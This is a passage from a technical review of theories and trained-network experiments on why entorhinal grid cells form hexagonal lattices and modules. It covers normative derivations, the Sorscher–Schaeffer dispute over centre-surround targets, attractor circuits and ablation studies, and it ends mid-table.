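The smallest constant that keeps a neuron's firing rate from going negative depends on which waves the neuron combines. The wave cos *x* dips to −1 and needs a constant of 1, which leaves a third of the neuron's squared activity to vary with position. Adding ½ cos 2*x* raises the lowest point to −0.75 and the varying share to 53 per cent. If the added wave has frequency √2 instead of 2, the troughs of the two waves almost coincide somewhere, so the constant has to be 1.5 and the share falls to 22 per cent. The varying share is therefore largest when a neuron combines a wave with its harmonics, the waves at whole-number multiples of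 its frequency. In two dimensions, the corresponding set of frequencies is a lattice, and the neuron's firing map also repeats on a lattice.

There are too few frequencies for each neuron to have its own set of harmonics. The neurons can all use the same set if their maps are shifted copies of one another, because a shift changes the phase of a wave but not its frequency. This explains why a module should exist, which coding efficiency alone could not do. When Dorrell and colleagues removed the path-integration constraint from their simulations, the cells fired in randomly placed bumps with no common lattice.

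At this stage every lattice does equally well, whatever its shape or spacing. To break the tie, the group gave each pair of positions a weight

*χ(x, x′) = 1 − e^(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²)*

which is small for pairs closer together than *l*. This favours frequencies below about 1/*l*. They also counted only the area the animal visits, of size *L*, which favours frequencies above about 1/*L*. The hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into the band between these limits. This is another band-pass filter, but its limits have a plain meaning, namely the resolution the animal needs and the size of the area it uses. The hexagons are not guaranteed, however. With 64 neurons, stripes and squares began to appear when *l* was small. At a tenth of *L*, 64 neurons did not form hexagons but 100 did.

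Gao's group obtained hexagonal grids by adding a local form of conformal isometry, in which a small step changes the activity by the same amount whatever its direction. They proved that a code made of three waves at equal angles satisfies both this condition and the update rule, but left open whether the condition requires a hexagonal pattern. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) objects that exact preservation of distances is hard to reconcile with the distorted lattices recorded in deformed rooms. It requires only that a module's activity patterns form a torus, which they still do when the lattice is stretched.

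The two models also differ in which constraints they need. Dorrell's derivation requires non-negativity, whereas Gao's model produced grids even without its non-negative readout weights. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that the equal-step condition might explain the difference, but they are not sure. Their set of constraints may therefore not be the only one sufficient for grid cells.

### Why several modules appear

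The squared-distance objective has an odd defect. It keeps rewarding the separation of patterns that are already far apart, and does so more the farther apart they are. The full objective of Dorrell and colleagues replaces the squared distance with a measure of confusion:

minimise *∬ e^(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²/2σ²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′*

Here *p* is how often the animal visits a position, and σ is roughly the distance at which a readout can tell two patterns apart. With σ = 1, moving two patterns from a distance of 1 to 1.5 lowers the exponential by 0.28, while moving them from 3 to 3.5 lowers it by only 0.009. The squared distance increases by 1.25 in the first case and 3.25 in the second. Dorrell and Whittington call squared-distance objectives linear, because they are linear in the overlap between patterns, and exponential ones nonlinear.

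The corridor shows why this matters for modules. Join its ends, so that spot 59 leads back to spot 0, and compare two ways of using twelve cells. A single module of twelve repeats every twelve spots and so gives the same pattern to five different spots. Modules of three, four and five give all 60 spots different patterns. If every cell has a mean squared activity of 1, the averages over all pairs of spots, leaving out χ, are:

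| Code | Mean squared distance (higher is better) | Confusion, σ = 1 (lower is better) | Confusion, σ = 2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module of 12 | 22 | 0.083 | 0.129 |
| Modules of 3, 4 and 5 | 18 | 0.020 | 0.146 |

A module of *n* cells adds 2(*n* − 1) to the mean squared distance. For a fixed number of cells, each extra module therefore lowers the total by 2, so a single module always scores highest, even though it gives spots 0 and 12 the same pattern. On the nonlinear measure with σ = 1, the three modules score about four times better than the single module. With σ = 2, the single module scores higher again, because patterns that differ in only one small module are now too similar.

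Two waves with harmonically related frequencies often return to their starting point together, so they give many positions similar patterns. The nonlinear objective penalises such pairs, but each neuron needs harmonics to keep its rate from going negative. Separate modules resolve this conflict by keeping harmonics within each module and using unrelated frequencies across modules. By the same reasoning, two modules should not be exactly aligned, since many of their frequencies would then point the same way. An approximate calculation by Dorrell and colleagues gives an optimal angle of 3 to 8 degrees between modules.

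In their simulations, as expected, a population of 64 neurons formed one hexagonal module when σ was large and several when it was small. The theory explains why there can be several modules, but it cannot predict the four or five found in rats without an independent estimate of σ. The lattices also became less hexagonal as the number of modules grew, which the group attributes to having too few neurons. There is no proof that the grid code is optimal. The choice of frequencies makes the problem hard to solve exactly, so the case for optimality rests on the arguments above and on numerical searches.

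Other models that show several modules often have them built in. Gao's group divided the cells into blocks before training, and *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar assumption.

### Which code is best under which conditions

Dorrell and Whittington brought these results together by optimising a code under each combination of conditions. They required firing rates to be non-negative and fixed the total activity at each position.

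| Neurons | Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Few | Nonlinear | Cells with several random fields | Several grid modules |
| More than there are positions | Either | Place cells | Place cells |

In the bottom row, place cells are the best code even when the code has to support path integration, because they are also easy to update. Place cells along the corridor are in effect one module whose period is the corridor's length, and with a cell for every position, no cell needs to fire at more than one. The limit on the number of frequencies hardly matters, because a large population can include all the waves that a narrow firing field needs.

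The best code for an animal that has to path-integrate could therefore be place cells, one grid module or several, depending on how many neurons are available and whether the objective keeps rewarding separation that is no longer useful. Neither factor is part of what we normally mean by "path integration", so if we say that grid cells are optimal for it, we are also claiming that neurons are scarce and that the brain can read out combinations of active cells.

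A rat has tens of thousands of grid cells, while a box one metre square has only 400 positions at a resolution of 5 centimetres. For that box alone, the rat would be in the bottom row of the table. Neurons are scarce only if the same population has to cover a much larger area, such as the square two kilometres across that Fiete and colleagues considered. The derivation therefore depends on how much space the code evolved to cover, which we cannot learn from recordings in a small enclosure.

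### A derivation from sequences of movements

*Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* (RG, Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the animal's path instead of its position. In its theory, two cells firing one after the other represent a direction of travel. The current cell and the animal's velocity must determine which cell fires next, and the reverse sequence must represent the reverse movement. The theory also assumes that the number of cells is finite and that each firing field has as many others as possible spaced evenly around it.

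Six equal circles fit around a seventh, so each cell needs six different neighbours and the smallest possible number of cells is seven. The solution is another stepping rule. The cells are numbered 0 to 6, and a step east adds 1, a step 60 degrees to the north of east adds 3, and a step 60 degrees to the north of west adds 2, starting again from 0 after 6. The opposite steps then add 6, 4 and 5. Each direction adds a different number, so two successive cells identify the direction of the step. The fields of any one cell form a hexagonal lattice, with a spacing √7 (about 2.65) times the distance between neighbouring fields of different cells. RG and colleagues prove that only this arrangement and its mirror image are possible with seven cells. Seven also matches the wave formula, in which three waves and a constant take up seven dimensions.

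The proof establishes uniqueness, which the wave-based derivation does not, but much of the result follows directly from its assumptions. The assumption that each field is evenly surrounded by others already implies that the fields of all the cells together are packed hexagonally. The proof must still show that each cell's own fields form a hexagonal lattice, which need not be true with more cells. With eight, for example, the lattices are rectangular or oblique.

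Hexagons are therefore optimal because they need seven cells rather than eight, and RG and colleagues argue that an eighth cell would not improve the resolution. But it would increase the area covered before the code repeats, which is useful to an animal that also has to know where it is. Real modules also have far more than seven cells, so the theory has to treat them as many overlapping sets of seven.

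In mice, the group measured an average ratio of grid spacing to field size of 2.39, somewhat below the predicted 2.65. This supports the theory only modestly, because the measured field size depends on the firing rate chosen to mark a field's edge. The theory also does not derive the existence of several modules. RG and colleagues propose that each module has twice as many fields per unit area as the module with the next larger spacing, which would give a spacing ratio of √2, close to the measured 1.42. They acknowledge that the factor of two still needs an explanation.

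Although their objectives differ, both derivations arrive at shifted copies of a lattice because the current cell and the movement must determine the next cell. That result seems more secure than either derivation's explanation of why the lattice is hexagonal.

### The missing heading-tuned cells

Neither derivation produces the heading-tuned conjunctive cells. In the matrix approach, the movement selects the weights *W(Δx)*, so no neuron has to represent the heading. RG and colleagues leave open how the brain combines the current cell with the velocity.

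In mechanistic models, conjunctive cells shift grid-cell activity as the animal moves. In a continuous attractor network, a circuit whose connections sustain a movable bump of activity, each grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice. These excite grid cells whose lattices are shifted in the direction the conjunctive cells prefer. When the animal heads north, the north-preferring cells are the most active and push the bump north. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from spike timing in animals match this pattern.

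The cells missing from the derivations are therefore probably the ones that carry out the update. The derivations apply the matrix *W(Δx)* without using any neurons, but a brain needs extra cells for each direction of movement. If the objective penalized those extra cells, a different code might be optimal.

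## Training experiments: when path-integrating networks develop grid-like units

Even if a grid code is the best one for an animal that path-integrates, a learning process may never find it. Training experiments test whether networks learn such a code. If grids appeared whenever a network learned to path-integrate, path integration would be a strong candidate for explaining them. Several groups reported something close to this between 2018 and 2023, but later experiments showed that the grids depend mainly on the output the network is trained to produce.

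### The first reports

*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) trained a network to output the animal's two coordinates. Its units could take positive and negative values. Some developed grid-like maps, and others were active in parallel bands. The grids were square in a square enclosure and hexagonal in a triangular one, so the walls seem to have shaped them. In rats, by contrast, the grids are hexagonal even in square boxes.

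Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, used a more elaborate design. They trained a recurrent network called an LSTM, which has gates that control what it stores and forgets. The LSTM fed a further layer with dropout, a technique that silences a random half of the units at each training step. The network had to produce the activity of simulated place cells with Gaussian fields from this layer. Grid-like units appeared in the dropout layer, whose units have no connections to one another. The group then built the network into an agent that learned to find goals in unfamiliar mazes, where it took shortcuts and outperformed an expert human player. DeepMind (2018), the company behind the work, called the units "strikingly similar to biological grid cells in foraging mammals".

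Sorscher and colleagues later compared the units in Banino's network with filtered noise. They generated random maps and removed all detail finer than two and a half cycles across the map, which leaves smooth blobs of similar size. When a map holds only a few blobs, some arrangements look roughly hexagonal by chance, and anyone who picks the best of several hundred units will find some of these. The network's units had no higher grid scores than the filtered noise. When a wall of the training box was removed and the simulated animal walked past it, the units' activities also usually stayed at the values they had reached at the boundary, whereas grid cells in animals continue their pattern.

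Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, varied the training of a similar network. Hexagonal maps appeared only when they combined a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, with a strict cap on unusually large changes. At a high learning rate, the lattices became four-sided. They also trained a memoryless network to infer position from camera images. It developed grid-like maps even though it had no movements to add up. They concluded that grid coding is an effective representation whatever the input.

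All these navigation networks had to produce place-cell activity, and that shared output is at least as good an explanation. When Li and colleagues let the place cells cover only part of the room, the network still reached a very low error but developed no clear grid structure.

### Nonnegative units and a centre-surround target

Sorscher and colleagues made the output one of their main variables. Their simplest network had 4,096 recurrent units, followed the standard update equation and reported its position through 512 simulated place cells scattered over a box 2.2 metres square. They repeated the comparison with an LSTM like Banino's, and with a one-layer network like that of Dordek and colleagues, which receives no movement signal. The three architectures gave the same results:

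| Place-cell target | Constraint | Maps of the hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Broad fields without a surround | None | Square lattices |
| Centre-surround fields | None | Irregular blobs |
| Centre-surround fields | Nonnegative activities or weights | Hexagonal lattices |

The ring of equally good waves predicts these patterns. But the one-layer network also produced hexagons, even though it cannot path-integrate, so path integration is not what makes the maps hexagonal. It does seem to align the lattices. Dorrell and Whittington point out that recurrent networks trained on centre-surround targets develop a single module with shared axes, which the target alone does not produce. Pettersen and colleagues found the same when they added path integration to their distance-preserving objective.

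The networks that developed hexagonal units differed from their predecessors in two ways. Replacing the tanh function with rectification, which keeps activities from falling below zero, raised the average grid score. Adding weight decay, a small penalty on large recurrent weights, let the networks track position well beyond the walls of the training box. Networks with and without negative activities both reached low errors inside the box, so by that measure the hexagons brought no clear advantage on the task.

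### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often a network that learns to path-integrate also develops grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, all in a box of the same size. They varied the recurrent architecture, activation function, training algorithm, loss, dropout, weight penalty, initial weights and random seed. The targets were Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, Gaussian place fields or one of two versions of centre-surround fields. Since they could not run every combination, they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which biased the search towards finding them.

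A network passed the path-integration test if its position error was below 10 centimetres, less than a twentieth of the box's width. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8. This grid-score test is very lenient, because a unit can pass with a triangular pattern that doesn't repeat. Most networks learned the task, but few had even one unit that scored above 0.8.

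Schaeffer and colleagues call any error below 10 centimetres optimal, so a network with an error of 9 centimetres passes, as does one with an error of 2. The sweep therefore shows that networks can path-integrate well without grids, but not that the best possible path integrator would lack them. The derivations in the previous section favoured grids only when neurons were scarce, and neurons were probably not scarce here. At a resolution of 10 centimetres the box has 484 distinguishable positions, while the standard network in these experiments had 1,024 units. Place cells would be the best choice according to Dorrell and Whittington's comparison of codes.

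The overall share of networks with grids is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many runs went to each setting, so comparing the targets is more informative. Networks trained to output Cartesian or polar coordinates did not develop grid cells. Cueva and Wei, however, had obtained square grids from coordinates, so some other feature of their set-up must have mattered. Gaussian place fields produced no grids either. Grids emerged only with some of the centre-surround targets.

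The successful target differs slightly from the one that the earlier papers describe. If *dᵢ* is the distance from the animal to the centre of place cell *i*, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of centre and surround, the target activity of that cell is

*pᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/2σ₁²) / Σⱼ e^(−dⱼ²/2σ₁²) − e^(−dᵢ²/2σ₂²) / Σⱼ e^(−dⱼ²/2σ₂²)*

The target is a difference of two softmaxes, each of which divides every cell's value by the total over all cells. Each softmax adds up to 1 over the population, so the target adds up to exactly zero at every position. The ring of equally good waves depends on this kind of cancellation.

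Schaeffer and colleagues found that the papers described a difference of two Gaussians with equal heights, while the accompanying code used softmaxes, although the methods section of the 2023 article by Sorscher and colleagues does print the softmax formula. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre, equal heights give it four times the mass, which exceeds the upper limit of about 1.4 times that the earlier calculation gave for a ring. Networks trained on the equal-height version formed no grids.

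Schaeffer's group then varied the heights of the centre and surround separately. No lattices appeared outside the range that allows a ring, as the theory predicts. Within that range, most networks scored no better than filtered noise. In a denser search of the range, one of 1,086 runs scored as well as the networks trained on softmaxes. In that run, the centre was 3.57 times as high as the surround. The surround was twice as wide, so it had 1.12 times the centre's mass, which is well within the range. Two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds scored poorly.

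It is not clear why softmaxes work so much better. One possible reason is that they cancel exactly everywhere, including beside the walls and where the randomly scattered place cells happen to be sparse, while Gaussians of fixed height cancel only on average.

Even with the softmax target, almost every run produced a single module, whereas real grid cells form several. Schøyen and colleagues reported the same result independently that year. The module's spacing grew steadily with the width of the target fields. When runs with different widths were treated as stand-ins for different modules, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the measured 1.4. The researcher therefore sets the grid spacing in these models by choosing the target width, so a match with the spacing in rats would not count as a successful prediction.

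In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells, which vary in field size, often have several fields, and cluster around borders, landmarks and rewards. Starting from the settings that had worked best, they gave each simulated place cell four fields on average and sampled field widths between 6 centimetres and 1 metre. The networks located the animal as accurately as before but no longer developed grid-like units.

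### What the theory had already ruled out

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that the results agree with their earlier theory, because hexagonal grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and don't emerge when it predicts they shouldn't.

This is a good answer for many of the negative results. A difference of Gaussians with equal heights has no ring, so the theory does not predict grids for it. Place fields of many sizes violate the assumption that the similarity of two positions depends only on the displacement between them. A count of failures across the sweep therefore includes many networks that the theory did not predict would succeed. The reply also disputed how fragile the successful cases are, showing that grids persisted when the centre width varied from 11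 to 13 centimetres in networks with 4,096 units. It included new code in which plain Gaussian targets produced square lattices.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) tested these points in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They repeated their original sweep of centre widths, from 8 to 20 centimetres, with 4,096 units, and grids again appeared at some widths but not at others. The small box may be part of the reason. By the earlier calculation, the centre width they found ideal, 12 centimetres, should give a spacing of about 90 centimetres, so fewer than two and a half spacings fit across the box. A slight change in centre width can then alter which waves fit between the walls.

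The new Gaussian code used an architecture close to Banino's, again with heavy dropout. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the training algorithm, the square lattices disappeared and path integration was no less accurate. Li and colleagues had also seen four-sided lattices at high learning rates. In the simpler recurrent network, none of the 19 Gaussian widths tested between 5 and 50 centimetres produced anything more grid-like than filtered noise, with or without negative activities.

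We can now set the theory's predictions beside what the simple recurrent networks did:

| Place-cell target | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussians | Lattices only as an effect of a small box | No better than noise |
| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | No lattice | No lattice |
| Difference of Gaussians within the ring range | Hexagons | Almost never |
| Difference of softmaxes | Hexagons | More often, depending on width and seed |
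| Varied widths and several fields | None, since the assumptions fail | No lattice |

The theory predicts well where grids will not appear, but a ring is not enough to produce them. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rectified networks trained on the softmax target learn square lattices alongside hexagonal ones. Switching from tanh to rectification raised square-symmetry scores even more than hexagonal-symmetry scores. They had trained these networks twenty times as long as Sorscher's group did, so unfinished training does not explain the squares.

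Part of the gap may arise because the theory derives the best map only for a unit whose activity is already a fixed function of position. At the start of training, a recurrent network has no such map, because reaching the same position along two paths produces two different activity patterns. The network must learn to integrate movement and produce the target at the same time, and the theory does not describe that process. So the theory may be right about the optimum but predict the results of training poorly.

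In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that the theory describes the structure of the targets and involves neither path integration nor the learning of recurrent networks. The softmax target does not make path integration more accurate, and networks that receive no velocity input develop grids when trained to reproduce it. Yet the published claims emphasize path integration. Banino's paper said that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate", and the highlights of Sorscher's 2023 article mention path integration and nonnegative firing but not the surround. The short summary on the same page does call centre-surround outputs essential, so the authors did not conceal the condition. The objection is still correct, because the results support the claim that hexagons follow from a certain kind of target and nonnegative activity, which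 is narrower than the claim that they follow from path integration.

### Would a brain use such a target?

Dorrell and Whittington separate two complaints that were conflated in this dispute. The first is that grids appear only for finely tuned parameters. They consider this "clearly not fatal", because the brain could have those parameters. Biological systems are often finely tuned, and evolution had a long time to tune them. The second is that the targets don't match recorded place cells. They consider this far more serious, because the shape of the target accounts for most of the explanation.

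There are two ways to defend the target. First, Sorscher and colleagues note that it need not consist of place cells. Any stable spatial responses with the same pattern of similarities would have the same effect, so the relevant population might be a different one. Second, they describe the surround as a property of the input to place cells, with grid cells exciting the place cells nearest the animal and inhibiting their neighbours. Since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, inhibiting a silent cell would not change its recorded spikes. Experimenters could look for the inhibition by measuring the inputs directly.

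But this second defence must also fit the anatomy. Xu and colleagues restrict their readout weights to positive values because the connections from grid cells to place cells are excitatory. The inhibition would therefore have to go through other neurons. That is possible, but there is currently no evidence for it, as Dorrell and Whittington say of the proposed link between place and grid coding.

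Tuning matters when researchers use a model to infer the function of grid cells. In the published reviews of Dorrell and Whittington's article, a referee distinguishes two uses of a normative model. One is to support a hypothesis about the function of grid cells by showing that they appear in the optimal solution under known biological constraints. The other is to help identify the biological parameters that grid cells require, when their function is already known. The referee notes that critics have faulted researchers who train networks for attempting both at once. If researchers assume that grid cells path-integrate and search for parameters that make them appear, they learn something about the parameters, but they cannot cite the grids as evidence that the cells' function is path integration.

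### Objectives that specify a good code

Researchers can instead drop the handcrafted target and require the properties of a good code directly. Xu and colleagues kept place cells as the output but gave them plain Gaussian fields. They also modified the network's input so that steps of equal length always change the activity by the same amount. Suppose one centimetre eastward would change the activity by 2 units and one centimetre northward by 1. The network divides each step by the change it would cause, so both directions have an equal effect. Hexagonal maps then appeared in linear networks and several nonlinear ones.

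Requiring equal steps in the room to produce equal steps in the neural code is easier to justify than adding an inhibitory surround. This condition also affects whether lattices form. The group had imposed it as a penalty in an earlier version, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that networks trained on Gaussian targets without that penalty formed no lattices. But the condition may produce hexagons through the same band-pass effect as the surround.

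Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) went further in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, where the network has no position targets of any kind. It receives movements and has to build a code that keeps places apart. Dorrell and Whittington list the ingredients:

- Each movement selects its own weight matrix, as in the derivations of Gao's and Dorrell's groups.
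- Activities cannot be negative, and the overall size of each activity pattern is fixed.
- A separation loss penalises different positions that have similar patterns. It uses the confusion measure from Dorrell's derivation.
- A capacity loss on the activity limits how much of the space of possible patterns the code can use.
- A conformal loss asks for equal changes in activity for equal steps.

Networks trained this way developed several modules, each with aligned lattices, although nobody had divided the units into modules beforehand. Earlier trained networks had not produced this result.

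The capacity loss limits how much capacity the network can use, which probably has the same effect as a shortage of neurons in the derivations. Without that limit, the network could give every place its own cells.

Judging by the models described earlier, path integration produces the order within each module, and the separation loss determines the number of modules. Dorrell and Whittington know of only one other normative model that derives several aligned modules as the best solution, Dorrell's own, and it uses the same separation measure. It is harder to say how much the architecture contributes, because using a separate matrix for each movement comes close to building in the update rule that makes modules useful.

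More recent work still reports grids from new objectives. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), a recurrent network path-integrates and predicts its future sensory state from its movements. It develops hexagonal grid-like units, which the study attributes to the demands of efficient self-prediction. Prediction is a more natural goal for an animal than reproducing a centre-surround code, but the claim resembles those of 2018 and needs the same evidence. The grids should appear across random seeds and different ways of encoding the sensory state, be more grid-like than filtered noise, and disappear when the network no longer has to predict.

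### Choosing an objective when the answer is known

The researchers who designed these objectives all knew what grid cells look like. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly improbable that training on path integration would have led anyone to predict grid cells before their discovery. Their sweep supports this. A researcher in 2004 would probably have trained a network to output coordinates or plain place fields, and would have found no hexagonal firing patterns.

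The same doubt applies to the objective the group proposed in its place. At the end of the 2022 paper, they guessed that five properties might together be sufficient for grid cells: nonnegative activity, a path-integrating code that works the same everywhere, a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, built-in error correction, and information spread evenly across cells. The 2023 networks were trained for a closely related list of properties, and they developed multiple modules. This was a successful prediction in a narrow sense, because the guess came first and could have failed. But theorists had identified the large capacity and the error correction by studying grid codes. Schaeffer and colleagues say they drew on four earlier lines of work on grid cells, so what was already known about grid cells influenced their choice of terms.

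The number of objectives researchers try also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each plausible objective has a 5 per cent chance of producing hexagons for reasons unrelated to the brain. If researchers try twenty, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A published success is therefore weak evidence unless we know how many failures preceded it, and the sweep was valuable partly because it reported the failures.

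An objective chosen with grid cells in mind can still be a good explanation if there are other reasons to accept it. Any animal that navigates benefits from telling places apart, so the separation loss would make sense even if nobody had recorded a grid cell. The softmax target has no comparable support, because it neither improves path integration nor resembles recorded place cells. The capacity and conformal losses are somewhere in between, because brains have limited resources but the modellers chose the particular form of the limit.

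A stronger test is to fix the objective and derive a prediction that played no part in choosing it. Continuous attractor models have passed such tests. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, these models predicted that the relations between grid cells would stay the same across environments and behavioural states, and recordings later confirmed this. Normative theories have a mixed record. Dorrell and Whittington report that the small angles predicted between neighbouring modules match measurements. But extending the same principles to three dimensions almost always gives several modules of densely packed lattices, while grid cells recorded from animals moving through three-dimensional space seem to have irregularly scattered fields.

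## How trained path integrators work inside, and what removing units shows

A grid-like map shows that a unit's activity varies regularly with position, but not that the unit helps to track position. It might only copy the result from other units. To find out, researchers have compared trained networks with a circuit that theorists designed by hand, and have removed units to see whether the network still works. They disagree about which units do the integrating.

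### The continuous attractor circuit

In the hand-designed circuit, neurons lie on an imaginary sheet where neighbours have slightly shifted firing maps. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) studies a version in which each neuron inhibits a ring of surrounding neurons and the whole sheet receives the same excitation. If the inhibition is strong enough, activity cannot stay uniform across the sheet. A slightly more active neuron suppresses its neighbours, which then inhibit it less. Activity gathers into bumps that settle into a triangular lattice.

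The connections are the same everywhere, so this lattice is equally stable wherever it lies on the sheet. The circuit therefore has a continuous range of stable patterns, which is why theorists call it a continuous attractor. When the animal stands still, the pattern stays in place and stores the animal's position.

Each neuron also has a preferred direction. It receives input from head-direction cells tuned to that direction, and its outgoing connections are shifted a few neurons the same way along the sheet. When the animal is still, neurons with opposite preferences push equally hard, so the pattern stays in place. When the animal moves, the neurons that prefer its heading push harder and shift the bumps that way, as the conjunctive cells do in animals. As the pattern moves, bumps pass over each neuron at regular intervals, so the neuron fires at places that form a lattice across the room.

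The push is easy to calculate on a ring of neurons, the one-dimensional version of the sheet. Let the neuron at angle θ have activity cos(θ − φ), a bump centred on the stored position φ, where negative values mean activity below average. One set of connections copies the bump shifted forward by an angle δ, and another copies it shifted back by δ. If movement *v*, between −1 and 1, sets their strengths to (1 + *v*)/2 and (1 − *v*)/2, the new activity is

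*(1 + v)/2 · cos(θ − φ − δ) + (1 − v)/2 · cos(θ − φ + δ) = cos δ cos(θ − φ) + v sin δ sin(θ − φ)*

This is again a bump, displaced by an angle ε with tan ε = *v* tan δ. For δ = 10 degrees, the bump doesn't move when *v* = 0, moves 5.04 degrees when *v* = 0.5 and moves 10 degrees when *v* = 1. The displacement is almost exactly proportional to the movement and doesn't depend on where the bump is, as path integration requires. When *v* = 0, the bump also loses about 1.5 per cent of its height at each step, which a working circuit has to restore.

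Burak and Fiete tested the full circuit on a rat's recorded path, using a sheet of 128 by 128 neurons with opposite edges joined. The error stayed below 15 centimetres over 260 metres and 20 minutes, compared with a grid spacing of about 48 centimetres. They estimated that such circuits, with noisy spiking and plausible network sizes, can integrate accurately for between 10 and 100 metres.

They also point out that in this circuit a sharp grid map is evidence of accurate integration. If the stored position drifted by half a grid spacing, a neuron would fire midway between its usual places and its map would blur. But in a network with several kinds of units, a sharp map shows only that some part of the network integrates accurately.

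### A torus in a trained network

Sorscher and colleagues looked for the same circuit in their rectified network of 4,096 units, which had learned to produce centre-surround place-cell activity. Starting from 10,000 positions in the box, they searched for activity patterns that persist when the simulated animal is still. These patterns lay roughly on a torus, the shape formed when two angles specify the position within a lattice. As the animal crossed the box, the activity went round the torus several times.

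To visualize the torus, the group measured the phase of each unit's map along three directions 60 degrees apart and used the phases to define six axes, two per direction. The stable patterns formed a ring when plotted on each direction's pair of axes. The six axes captured 52 per cent of the variance in the network's activity. A separate test counted the loops and cavities in a cloud of data points, and its result also matched a torus.

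The connections were harder to interpret. The group used the phases to arrange the units on a 64 by 64 sheet. A single unit's outgoing connections had no discernible structure, but the average over all units had a clear centre and surround. The shifts in the connections formed one cluster around zero, whereas in a hand-designed circuit they fall into separate groups that push in different directions. Yet the effect of a movement, summed over all the units, excited the leading edge of each bump and inhibited the trailing edge, so the network does push bumps, but only through the combined effect of its units.

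This is good evidence that the network stores position in an attractor, but it doesn't identify the units responsible. Two angles specify a position on a torus, and separate groups of units can each encode one. Band cells, which are active in parallel stripes, encode position along one direction only. Two sets with stripes in different directions therefore also form a torus and would produce rings on Sorscher's axes. Band cells also have no natural place on a two-dimensional sheet, so arranging all the units on one could have hidden a simpler mechanism.

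The activity outside the six axes may matter too. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) divides the connections of trained path integrators into a core and a scaffold. The core has low rank, so it can pass on only a few independent patterns of activity, and it accounts for the dominant dynamics. The high-rank scaffold helps the network stay precise and cope with unfamiliar inputs. An account of the dominant dynamics can therefore leave out connections the network needs to be accurate.

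### Removing units

Sorscher's group ranked the units by grid score and set the activity of selected units to zero at every time step. Removing the highest-scoring units made the position estimate much worse, while removing the lowest-scoring ones had comparatively little effect. They concluded that the grid units form the core of the path integrator.

They think the irregular units help with readout instead. They reconstructed the place-cell output from increasing numbers of units, starting with the most grid-like. The reconstruction kept improving as they added irregular units, but with perfect artificial grids it soon stopped improving.

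Schøyen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a 2023 article on path integration in virtual agents. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the network could path-integrate without its grid cells, and the band-like cells it had learned seemed to do the path integration.

Pettersen and colleagues found something similar in a recurrent network trained to preserve distances, without a place-cell target. In *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, they cut the velocity inputs to subsets of units and measured how much each subset contributed to path integration. Units with higher grid scores contributed less. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* path-integrates without grid cells, as do most networks in Schaeffer's sweep, but grid cells may still perform path integration in networks that have them.

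In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) instead compared removing the units with the highest grid, band or border scores (border units are active along the walls) with removing randomly chosen units. In networks trained to track a single agent, removing any of the three groups increased the error more than random removal did.

### Two rings instead of one sheet

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, sorted units by their firing maps and cut the connections between groups to trace how information flows among them. Velocity reaches the band cells first. Band and grid cells then carry out path integration together, and the grid cells pass the location to the output.

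Dorrell and Whittington explain this as splitting one two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. Each set of band cells forms a ring attractor like the one calculated above and integrates movement along its own direction. The standard recurrent network suits this solution because each unit receives the movement through only two weights, one for each coordinate, so its direct input depends only on how far the animal moves along one direction.

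A network can build grid cells from these rings without further integration. Suppose the two sets of stripes have the same spacing and cross at 60 degrees. A unit that adds the activity of one band cell from each ring and responds only above a threshold is active where their stripes cross. Those crossings form a hexagonal lattice. If the stripes crossed at right angles, the lattice would be square.

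The same construction works in terms of waves. Let *a* and *b* be the angles stored in the two rings. The sum

*cos a + cos b + cos(a + b)*

is a hexagonal pattern made of three waves. The third wave needs no ring of its own because its phase is the sum of the other two.

The rings already encode the animal's position, so the grids need another explanation. Dorrell and Whittington attribute them to the training objective, which acts as a band-pass filter and specifically encourages grid cells. Units built from the same two rings would have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, differing only by a shift. This could explain why adding path integration aligns the lattices, which are rotated relative to one another when the target is used alone.

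Chu's group gives the grid cells a larger role than this, since in its account they take part in the integration. But in both accounts, the band cells are the first to integrate the velocity and the grid cells supply the output. This reverses the division of labour that Sorscher's group proposed, in which the grid units integrate and other units improve the readout.

### Why the ablations disagree

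The architecture probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sorscher's and Schøyen's groups both used standard recurrent networks. The experiments differ more in how they selected and damaged units:

| Experiment | Intervention | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
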